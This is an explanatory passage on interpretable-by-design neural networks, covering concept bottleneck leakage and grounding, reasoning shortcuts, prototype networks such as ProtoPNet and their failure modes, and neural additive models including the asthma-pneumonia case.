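A second difficulty is that users rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make an answer worse. The invented network in the previous section gave melanoma a probability of 73%, based on activations of 0.8 for "irregular border" and 0.3 for "several colours". Suppose the mole really is a melanoma, with a smooth border and several colours. A doctor who corrects only the border lowers the probability to 20%. Correcting the colours as well raises it to 50%. The border correction was accurate, but the error it removed had been offsetting the error in the colours.

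In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied whether such corrections do harm on average. They define harm as the increase in average loss when someone replaces a given set of predicted concepts with their true values and leaves the unnamed units unchanged. Their results limit the earlier defence.

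They proved that sufficiency and localisation do not rule out harm. For any error rate p below one half, they can construct a case in which the encoder gets a concept wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). When p is 1%, this shortfall is about 0.08 bits. Correcting the concept can nevertheless increase the average squared error by any chosen amount. (The amount is unlimited only because the answer can be an arbitrarily large number. For a probability of melanoma, squared error can't exceed 1.)

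The harm arises because the predictor learns to use the concepts and the unnamed units together. For example, an unnamed unit might add 3 to the melanoma score whenever the encoder misses a faint irregular border. When the doctor marks the border as irregular by hand, the concept also adds 3, so the network counts the same evidence twice.

As already acknowledged in the defence, its two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because a badly trained predictor could ignore the concepts. The new proof shows that corrections can do harm even when the predictor is the best possible one for the uncorrected numbers. The proof relies on a constructed case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but Verghese and colleagues also found more harm in experiments when the concept lists were less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty reduced the harm from correcting everything but didn't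 reliably prevent harm from partial corrections, so Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty for any increase in loss as corrections accumulate. Using both penalties substantially reduced the harm and preserved accuracy. A model with leakage can therefore still benefit from corrections, provided that its training includes the kind of partial correction that users will make.

### What it costs to remove leakage

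The simplest remedy is to round every activation to 0 or 1 before the predictor sees it, which researchers call using hard concepts. This removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 in the mole example. In Park's experiments, rounding reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on birds was 67.3% with hard concepts and 67.5% with soft ones, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 38.0% with hard concepts and 39.3% with soft ones. On Shapes3D, however, a network that passed on rounded concepts reached only 30%, compared with 100% for the standard model. Rounding reduces accuracy much more when the named concepts leave out much of the information the task needs.

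Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise the extra information during training. A small component predicts each concept's internal number from the concept's true label, and the penalty grows with the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the property is present and −3 when it is absent. Training therefore pushes the internal number for irregular borders towards the same value in all moles that have them, whatever their diagnosis. The table compares a standard concept model with one trained under the strongest version of this penalty. "Leakage" is the share of the uncertainty about relevant but unnamed properties that the internal numbers remove.

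| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the artificial images, the penalty removed all the leakage it was meant to remove. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. Almudévar and colleagues concede that complete removal is difficult on varied images. They also argue that the loss of accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it means predictions rely less on unnamed information. That is reasonable for judging the explanation, but a hospital would still have to weigh a clearer explanation against missed melanomas. A weaker penalty sometimes avoids the loss of accuracy.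 On birds, the mildest setting reached 78.3%, slightly above the standard model, though it reduced leakage only from 3.8% to 3.4%.

### Detectors that follow the wrong cue

Even a concept activation that carries only one piece of information may carry the wrong one. If ink appeared beside every mole with an irregular border in the training set, and beside no others, the encoder could learn to detect ink and still match every label. Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing what a concept means (semantics) from detecting it in data (grounding). A clear definition of "irregular border" settles the semantics but does not ensure that the encoder detects irregular borders.

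High accuracy on the final task is not evidence that a network's concepts are well grounded. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They studied networks in which engineers add a concept layer after training and leave the original encoder unchanged. "Post-hoc" refers to when engineers add the concepts, and the network's answer does pass through them. The researchers replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, which were random weighted sums of the encoder's outputs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose as they added more of these sums, and networks with real concept lists of the same size were only marginally more accurate.

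An invented example shows why this works. Suppose an encoder outputs 2 and −1 for an image. A layer labels the sum 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 as "striped" and the sum 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3 as "red". The labels are meaningless, but solving two equations recovers 2 and −1 from −1 and 3. A predictor can learn to do this during training and then compute whatever the original network computed. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this exact recovery is possible when the encoder's outputs lie in a flat space of m dimensions and the layer has at least m random concepts. Since m can be much smaller than the number of encoder units, a fairly short list of concepts may be enough.

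To test grounding directly, the researchers used artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, sorted into 36 classes. They first let each network learn its own final step. They then replaced this step with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, which works only if each concept detector detects the concept it is named after.

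| How the concept detectors learned | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned final step | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
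| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every network looked almost perfect with a learned final step, which had adapted to whatever the detectors produced. The second row is a case of distribution shift. The detectors recognised stripes in abstract patterns with 98% accuracy but were much less accurate on striped objects. The networks in the last three rows used labels from vision models that relate images to text or find features in images. With labels from Grounding DINO, the true rule did barely better than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. Concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that usually outputs "no" is usually right.

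Random labeling mistakes did little damage because, unlike systematic ones, they cancel out over many examples. If a vision model labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, a detector trained on those labels will learn to detect water. The detector stays accurate if the label errors are, on average, uncorrelated with the encoder's internal numbers.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring this correlation to choose between labeling models, but their own results are a reason for caution. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three vision models (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but gave by far the worst result with the true rule. The size of the errors also matters. The test was also hard for these models, which learned from natural photographs but had to label geometric shapes on a white background.

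Their check for distribution shift is more convincing. An engineer trains a simple classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across the researchers' datasets, this estimate correlated with the loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9. The check needs no concept labels for the task images, so engineers could run it before using a network at a new hospital.

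Another kind of test changes one property and leaves the rest of the image alone. Standard bird datasets are poorly suited to this because they label attributes by species, so a network can recognise a crow and report "black wings" without examining the wings. In 2025, Bader and colleagues released SUB, a benchmark of 38,400 generated bird images, each showing a familiar species with one substituted attribute, such as a different wing colour or belly pattern. Concept bottleneck models struggled to identify the substituted attributes. Generated images differ from photographs in other ways, so the benchmark may exaggerate the failure somewhat.

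Concepts can also be too narrow for new cases. In one experiment with the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the general concept of foot shape with six concepts, one for each specific foot shape in the training data. Of the test robots, 40% had one of four new foot shapes, so the correct value of all six concepts was "absent". The corrected concepts therefore did not indicate whether the feet were pointy or flat, although the robot's type depended on it. With all concepts corrected, the network correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the general concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

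A side channel didn't solve this problem. In a concept embedding model, the vectors for robots with new feet still contained the shape. A small classifier trained on such robots recovered it with 99% accuracy, but one trained on familiar robots managed between 30% and 90%, depending on the run. The vectors held the information in a form the predictor hadn't been trained to use. Distribution shift can also make leaked information misleading. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported that corrections to leaky networks can stop helping on unfamiliar images, because they leave the corrupted extra information in place.

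The most direct way to fix poor grounding is to label the concepts accurately on images from the task itself. For a task with m concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that this costs m times as much as labeling the answers alone. Labels from a vision model are cheaper, but any consistent mistake in them becomes part of what the concept means.

### Right answers from swapped meanings

In some neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network passes its concepts to a logical rule that a person has written. Because the rule is fixed, a user can verify this last step completely. But training usually provides only the answers, so the network has to learn the concepts that lead to them. It can learn the wrong concepts even with unlimited data and perfect accuracy.

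Suppose the rule is "answer yes if exactly one of A and B is true", and the network outputs the opposite of the true value for both concepts.

| True A | True B | Correct answer | Reported A | Reported B | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | No |

Two values differ exactly when their opposites differ, so the network always gives the right answer even though it gets both concepts wrong every time. Its training loss is already as low as it can be, so training on more examples of the same kind does nothing to correct the concepts, and testing its answers can't reveal the problem.

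This is a reasoning shortcut. In the notation of *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), β is the rule that turns concepts c into an answer, and α is a relabeling of the concepts. A shortcut is a relabeling that changes the concepts' meaning but not the answer, so that β(α(c)) = β(c). In the example, each of the four combinations of A and B can become either of the two combinations with the same answer, which gives 2⁴ = 16 relabelings. One is the intended meaning, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

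The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Either one is enough to require a stop, so a network can activate "red light" for both and still stop correctly every time. Its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would then include a red light that isn't there.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. In the paper's example, engineers allow an emergency vehicle to proceed if there are no pedestrians. The network has been reporting pedestrians as red lights, so the "pedestrian" concept stays inactive and the vehicle drives on. Formal verification doesn't solve this, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is active doesn't guarantee that it stops for people in the road if the activation doesn't track them.

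The concepts are identifiable, which means that training can determine what they stand for, when the intended assignment is the only one that fits. Marconato and colleagues explain that this depends on the rule, the cases in the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the training loss.

Suppose the network in the A-and-B example has two separate detectors, one that sees only A's part of the image and one that sees only B's. Only two of the 16 assignments then remain possible, the correct one and the one that inverts both concepts. Adding a second question, "are both A and B true?", leaves only the correct one, because inverting the concepts would turn "both true" into "both false" and give the wrong answer. Training the network to also reconstruct the image from its concepts would not have removed the inversion, because inverted concepts hold the same information as correct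 ones. It would, however, make it harder for one concept to stand for both pedestrians and red lights, because the network can't redraw the image from a signal that doesn't distinguish them.

With separate detectors for pedestrians and red lights, the car's rule has only one solution, provided that training includes each hazard on its own. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, the red-light detector is enough for every correct stop, and the pedestrian detector could stay inactive. Separate detectors are also easier to build for a toy problem than for a dashboard camera, where pedestrians and traffic lights can appear almost anywhere in the picture.

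Engineers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and provides an algorithm that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. The check finds faults in the rules, but it can't show that a particular network has learned the right concepts.

Concept labels are again the most reliable remedy. With two separate detectors in the A-and-B example, a single image labeled "A is true" rules out the inversion. Real networks have more ways to confuse concepts, so they need more labels. Adding questions, as above, requires answers to those questions for the training images and an expert who can write rules for them. Engineers can also ground concepts in prototypes by supplying a few labeled examples of each concept. The network then assigns a new case to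 the concept whose examples it most resembles. This needs far fewer labels, but the examples must separate the concepts. If every example of a pedestrian also contains a red light, the network can still confuse the two. Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that don't need extensive labeling an open problem.

When labels are unavailable, a network can still show that the meanings of its concepts are ambiguous. If the correct and inverted meanings fit equally well, it should give A and B a probability of 50% each. Many neuro-symbolic networks can't do this because they treat concepts as independent. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of A and B is present. Two independent concepts at 50% differ only half the time, so the answer would also be uncertain, and training pushes the network towards one of the two meanings. One remedy is to train several networks whose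 concept predictions differ. Another is to let one network assign 50% each to "A without B" and "B without A", which makes the answer certain while the concepts remain uncertain. Such a network can't explain its answer to a user, but it can show engineers which concepts to label.

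## How does a network decide by comparing a case with examples?

A prototype network learns a set of typical examples, or parts of examples, from images labelled only with the right answer. It scores a new image by how closely the image resembles them. The explanation is a series of paired pictures, which researchers sum up as "this looks like that". The network doesn't need the list of named properties that a concept bottleneck model requires, or the labels that such a model usually needs for them.

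*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known design. An earlier prototype network compared whole images and drew its prototypes with a decoder, a second network that turns internal numbers back into pictures. The decoder failed to draw realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs, so ProtoPNet shows pieces of real training images instead.

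### From patches to a score

ProtoPNet's encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented as a list of at least 128 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network for 200 bird species had ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. ProtoPNet computes its scores in four steps.

1. Compare every prototype with every patch by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. The result is the squared distance, d².
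2. Turn each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.
3. For each prototype, keep only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. For each class, multiply these similarities by weights and add them up to get the logit.

An invented network for moles has two prototypes and uses only two numbers per patch. One prototype, (0.8, 0.5), comes from the edge of a melanoma, and the other, (0.1, 0.8), from the edge of a harmless mole. In a new photograph, the patch nearest to both is (0.9, 0.2). Its squared distance from the melanoma prototype is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and from the harmless one 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are ln(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40 and ln(2/1.0001) = 0.69. A perfect match would score 9.21, and a very distant patch would score close to 0. (Some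 later papers put the plain distance d into the formula instead of d², which changes the scores but not the ranking of the patches.)

Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The melanoma logit is 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 2.05, and the harmless logit is 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.51, which gives melanoma a probability of 93%. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a melanoma because it doesn't look harmless". If they reach zero, the logits are 2.40 and 0.69, and the probability of melanoma falls to 85%.

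In an example from Chen and colleagues, the network recognised a red-bellied woodpecker partly because the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.50 and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.39.

### Where the prototypes come from

Training has three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes are trained together, with two terms added to the usual task loss. One term pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and the other pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. This encourages the network to pick out parts that distinguish a species, such as a wing bar, even though the training images have no labels for wings or other parts.

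The next stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the numbers representing the nearest patch in the training images of its class. The picture beside a score then shows the patch whose numbers the network compares with the new image. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it doesn't change answers that were already correct and confident. Finally, training adjusts the weights in the sum while everything else stays fixed.

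To show where a prototype matched, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six encoders. On cropped bird photographs, it was more accurate than an ordinary network with the same encoder in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. With ResNet-34, a widely used encoder, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary network. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but a reader then has three times as many prototypes to look at.

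### Later designs

Even 2,000 prototypes are too many to inspect, and many are near-duplicates. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on such networks and named the number and quality of prototypes as the main open problem. Several designs address parts of this problem.

| Problem | Design | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate prototypes | ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | Merges similar prototypes, or lets classes share a common pool |
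| Long sums | ProtoTree | Replaces the sum with a tree of questions about whether a part is present |
| Matches that look wrong to people | PIP-Net | Trains the encoder to give two altered copies of an image the same prototypes |
| One patch can be ambiguous | ProtoConcepts | Shows several patches for each prototype |
| A match may rest on colour or on shape | LucidPPN | Makes the role of colour explicit |

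Other designs change how much of a case the network compares. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes XProtoNet, which lets the matching region vary in size and position. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) write that PivotTree compares whole cases instead of parts, so it can also be applied to tables and time series.

PIP-Net's designers also wanted it to abstain when nothing in an image matched a prototype, as Phillips and colleagues asked of a bird classifier given a picture of an apple. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behaviour when they showed bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. The networks accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar and never abstained.

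Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation. Of the 53 papers in their survey, 42 dealt with images. The number of papers per year has fallen since 2023, and they suggest that the difficulty of the open problems may be one reason.

### What "this looks like that" asserts

In the mole example, a similarity of 2.40 certainly entered the sum, so the explanation meets the nativeness condition from Guide Labs. But the design doesn't guarantee that the score came from the pixels inside the rectangle, or that the two mole edges are alike in some way a person can see, though a doctor who sees them side by side will probably assume both.

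ProtoPNet measures distance between lists of numbers from an opaque encoder. Two patches can have similar numbers because of their colour, texture or shape, or because of something people don't notice. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network that sorted neighbourhoods by house prices. Its rectangles covered several objects, and nobody could tell which of them mattered. Researchers have also found that people's judgements of similarity clearly differ from the similarity scores of such networks.

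*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstration of the problem. The researchers added noise to bird photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The network still named the right species, but it now matched its "head" prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. With one encoder, the researchers could move at least one of the five best matches to a different place in 99.5% of 200 test photographs.

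Noise like that doesn't occur by accident, so their other experiment matters more in practice. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. The network classified 80% of test images correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 45% when none were. Similarity scores also dropped sharply without the compression, although the patches looked the same to a person. The network had been using traces of compression to recognise species, but its explanations had shown heads and wings.

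*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a post-hoc method that can help show what a match in ProtoPNet depends on. The reader then needs a second explanation to understand the first, which interpretability by design was meant to avoid. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) includes this information in the similarity score. Following a psychological theory, the network computes similarity from the features two things share and the features only one has. On handwritten digits, the prototypes for 1 and 9 share slanted vertical lines, and the 9 also has a loop at the top. This shows a reader how the two digits are alike, provided each feature is what it looks like.

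### Pixels outside the rectangle

Each of the 49 lists of numbers belongs to one place in the grid, but the encoder computes it from a much larger area of the image. So although the rectangle shows where the match is, the pixels that caused the match may extend well beyond the rectangle.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues used bird photographs to test whether a prototype's similarity score depends only on what is inside its rectangle. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score, left everything inside its rectangle untouched, and searched for small changes to the rest of the picture that would lower the score. In ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and the network's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

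They also tested a remedy. During training, they showed the network each photograph a second time with everything outside the rectangle covered, and penalized it if the map of similarities changed. They also hid random blocks of the photographs. The table gives the best version of the remedy for each design. For TesNet, another successor of ProtoPNet, that version used only the random blocks.

| Network | Fall in similarity, normal training | Fall in similarity, corrective training | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, corrective |
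|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

For three of the four designs, the remedy nearly removed the effect without reducing accuracy, though the penalty lengthened training by about 40%. ProtoPool improved much less. Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy, and ProtoTree's fell to 72.4% at the highest setting.

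The 23.7% fall shows that parts of the image outside the rectangle can affect the score. Because it comes from a search for the worst possible change, it doesn't mean that ordinary backgrounds supply about a quarter of the score. The remedy is the most successful one in this area, but it only makes the rectangle more accurate. A network that uses nothing outside the rectangle can still match two mole edges by their colour when the doctor thinks it is comparing their shape.

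Hoffmann and colleagues had less success making the similarity itself more stable. Training networks on images with deliberately misleading noise cut the success rate of their stomach experiment from 99.5% to 34%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 76% to 56%, a loss few users would accept. Compression was easier to deal with. When they compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose from 45% to 76%, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely stable. This fix worked because they knew which irrelevant cue to look for.

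### Convincing pictures

Baniecki and Biecek replaced all the prototypes in a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier, a successor of ProtoPNet called ProtoViT, still identified 85.7% of the birds, down from 87.2% with bird prototypes. With the smallest encoder they tested, accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. Some of the explanations matched a bird's eye to a headlight, or a blue bird to a blue car.

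The learned weights probably account for much of this, as they did with the random concepts that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, so high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are sensible. Absurd prototypes are at least easy to notice. When the prototypes are birds, a person sees a wing in both the case and the prototype, assumes the network has compared wings, and has no reason to check. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

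Someone who controls training can hide the real reason for a decision. In medical PIP-Nets, a small mark in the corner of an image reversed about 85% of the decisions, while the prototypes in the explanation stayed close to the original ones.

A picture can also mislead without any tampering. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look Like a 0?* (2025) describes a network that separates handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. A decoder draws its four prototypes. One is clearly a zero, and the 12 test images closest to it are all zeros. But when the researchers converted that prototype's weights into shares, 66% went to "other digits", so resembling it counted as evidence against being a zero. The network still classified those 12 images correctly, presumably because the other prototypes outweighed this one.

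In a related experiment on all ten digits, the researchers fixed the prototypes at random values before training. Accuracy was about the same, and the decoder still produced sharp digits. A sharp picture is therefore evidence that the decoder works, but it reveals little about how the network uses the prototype.

This is one prototype on a very easy task. ProtoPNet has some protection against the fault, because each prototype comes from an image of the class it represents and starts with a positive weight for that class. Printing the weight next to the picture would reveal the contradiction in either network.

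### Labels and human inspection

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models would resist the car substitution, because training ties each concept to labels. A person could also compare a named concept with the image and more easily notice that something was wrong. They did not test this, and they concede that an attacker could target the labels instead, for example when a vision model supplies them. The labelled examples that Marconato and colleagues recommend for grounding concepts apply the same idea to prototypes. But requiring labels removes one of ProtoPNet's main attractions, that nobody has to annotate the parts of an image. LucidPPN avoids most of that work by making only colour explicit, but it leaves shape and texture unexplained.

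Another option is to let people remove bad prototypes. Chen and colleagues already removed some automatically. Their program could discard a prototype if the training patches closest to it came from several species, because such a prototype usually showed background. That rule misses a background that always appears with one species, such as water behind a seabird. In ProtoPDebug, a person therefore inspects the prototypes and corrects the network. Another method trains a model on people's preferences and uses it to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes.

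Elhadri and colleagues point out that both methods need prototypes with a single clear meaning, since nobody can judge a patch that stands for several things. But on medical images, prototype networks often learn many irrelevant prototypes and few distinct ones. Duplicates probably also make removal less effective, because if a doctor deletes a prototype that shows ink on the skin, another may still respond to ink.

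### Tracing an ordinary network's decisions to its training cases

ProtoPNet stores a limited number of examples and compares new images with them. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether an ordinary network's decisions can be traced to all of its training cases, even though the network was not built to make comparisons. It uses case-based decision theory as its model, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In this theory, a person values an action by recalling past cases and adding up the action's payoffs in them, weighted by each case's relevance to the present. The weights can be zero but not negative.

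Yan and colleagues fit a weighted sum of the numbers that a trained network computes just before its final step, to predict each action's payoff in a given case. The predicted payoff equals a sum over training cases, Σ αᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ is what the action earned in case i and αᵢ = φᵢᵀG⁻¹φ is the weight on that case. Here φᵢ and φ are the network's numbers for case i and for the new case, and G is a matrix that summarises all the training cases.

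If the network produces only one number per case, G is the sum of the squares of the training cases' numbers. Suppose three training cases have the numbers 1, 2 and −1, so that G = 6, and a new case has the number 3. The coefficients are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. If an action earned 2, 3 and 1 in the three cases, its score is 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5. The third case lowers the score even though the action made money in it, which makes no sense if the coefficient measures relevance.

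This is a post-hoc explanation, because the fitted sum is separate from the network's own final step. Yan and colleagues therefore derive a condition for trusting it. If the fitted scores differ from the network's by at most 0.2, and the best action leads by more than 0.4, the network must choose the same action. The condition held for 95.5% of inputs in a task on electricity market bidding, 91.9% in one on predicting income, and 79.9% in one on credit card defaults. On artificial data where the true contribution of every case was known, the recovered contributions correlated with the true ones at 0.60, while those from three existing methods correlated at close to zero.

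The researchers examined 250 inputs from the bidding task, and every one had some negative coefficients, so none of those decisions could be read as a weighing of relevant past cases. The researchers also compared the network with a model that does follow case-based decision theory. The two chose the same bid 95.9% of the time, but their reasons matched much less closely. For the most aggressive bid, the correlation between the network's scores and the support from past cases was only 0.11.

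## Can a network account for each input's part in its decision?

Yan and colleagues divided a network's score among its training cases. Researchers more often divide a score among the inputs, such as a patient's age or the pixels of a photograph, and call each input's share an attribution. Post-hoc methods estimate attributions for networks that don't compute them. Other networks compute attributions and add them up to get their answer, so the attributions don't have to be estimated.

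### One curve per input

Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, built one out of neural networks. Every input gets a small network of its own, which receives that input and nothing else, and the model adds the outputs to a starting value β:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

For a yes-or-no question, the score is a logit. Training adjusts all the small networks together.

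One of these small networks may have three layers and 160 units, so its weights are as hard to read as any other network's. But it has only one input and one output, so a single curve shows everything it does. In the invented example of additive contributions, a mole's diameter contributed 0.7 of the total logit of 1.5. If the curve shows a contribution of 0.2 for a smaller diameter, the logit for an otherwise identical mole of that size is exactly 1.0.

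The sum alone doesn't determine the height of each curve, because adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another changes no prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A positive contribution then means the input raises the score above the average.

How much accuracy the additive model loses depends on whether the inputs act separately. In predicting deaths in intensive care, it scored 0.830 and an ordinary network 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On Californian house prices, its error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the ordinary network and 0.728 for a plain weighted sum. Geography probably explains part of the gap between the additive model and the ordinary network. The curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an additive model has to add the same amount to the price of every house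 at that longitude, however far north or south it is. Engineers can add terms for pairs of inputs and show each as a heat map, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

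Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their death rate.

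The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model built from decision trees. It used 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, plus ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of those facts. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it was about as accurate as the old neural network. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier project had missed. An expert can repair such a model by setting a curve to zero or redrawing it.

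Nothing in the model indicated a problem with the asthma curve. The curve described the data correctly, and patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so redrawing it would probably have made the test predictions slightly worse. The data didn't record how patients with asthma would have fared at home, and only people who knew about hospitals could supply that information. Caruana adds that whether the pattern is right or wrong depends on its use. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive should keep it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

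Experts can only catch patterns that conflict with something they know. In the same model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and insurance, but they find the second harder to explain. They list overfitting, related inputs, unmeasured causes and a real effect among the possibilities, and experts can't tell which applies by looking at the curve.

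Leaving asthma out of the training data wouldn't solve the problem either, because related inputs can carry the same pattern. Caruana recommends keeping such an input during training and editing its curve afterwards, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend the same for race in data on rearrest. But deleting the asthma curve removes the whole effect only if no other curve shares it. The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose curves could share it.

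### Different curves, same predictions

Suppose a clinic measures every mole's diameter twice, once with a ruler (a) and once from the photograph (b), and the two always agree in the training data. Three additive models could then make identical predictions:

| Model | Credit to a when both are 1 | Credit to b when both are 1 | Score when both are 1 | Score when a = 1 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
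| 2a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3a − b | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first model, the photograph has no effect on the score. In the second, it matters as much as the ruler, and in the third, a larger diameter in the photograph counts against melanoma. Each explanation describes its own model exactly, but no amount of data in which a equals b can show which model to prefer. The choice matters because the three scores differ if the camera fails and b reads 0.

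Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that an additive model can divide credit differently among inputs that aren't identical and still make nearly the same predictions. This can happen when some curve of one input roughly equals a sum of curves of the others. The model can then add a multiple of the first curve and subtract the same multiple of the others.

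They demonstrate this on artificial data with seven inputs. The outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 is nearly the square of input 3. A neural additive model given inputs 1, 5 and 6 had an error of 0.528, and one given inputs 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539. Random noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5, so the two models are almost equally good. But the second model's curves show input 3 contributing to the outcome, although it has no direct effect.

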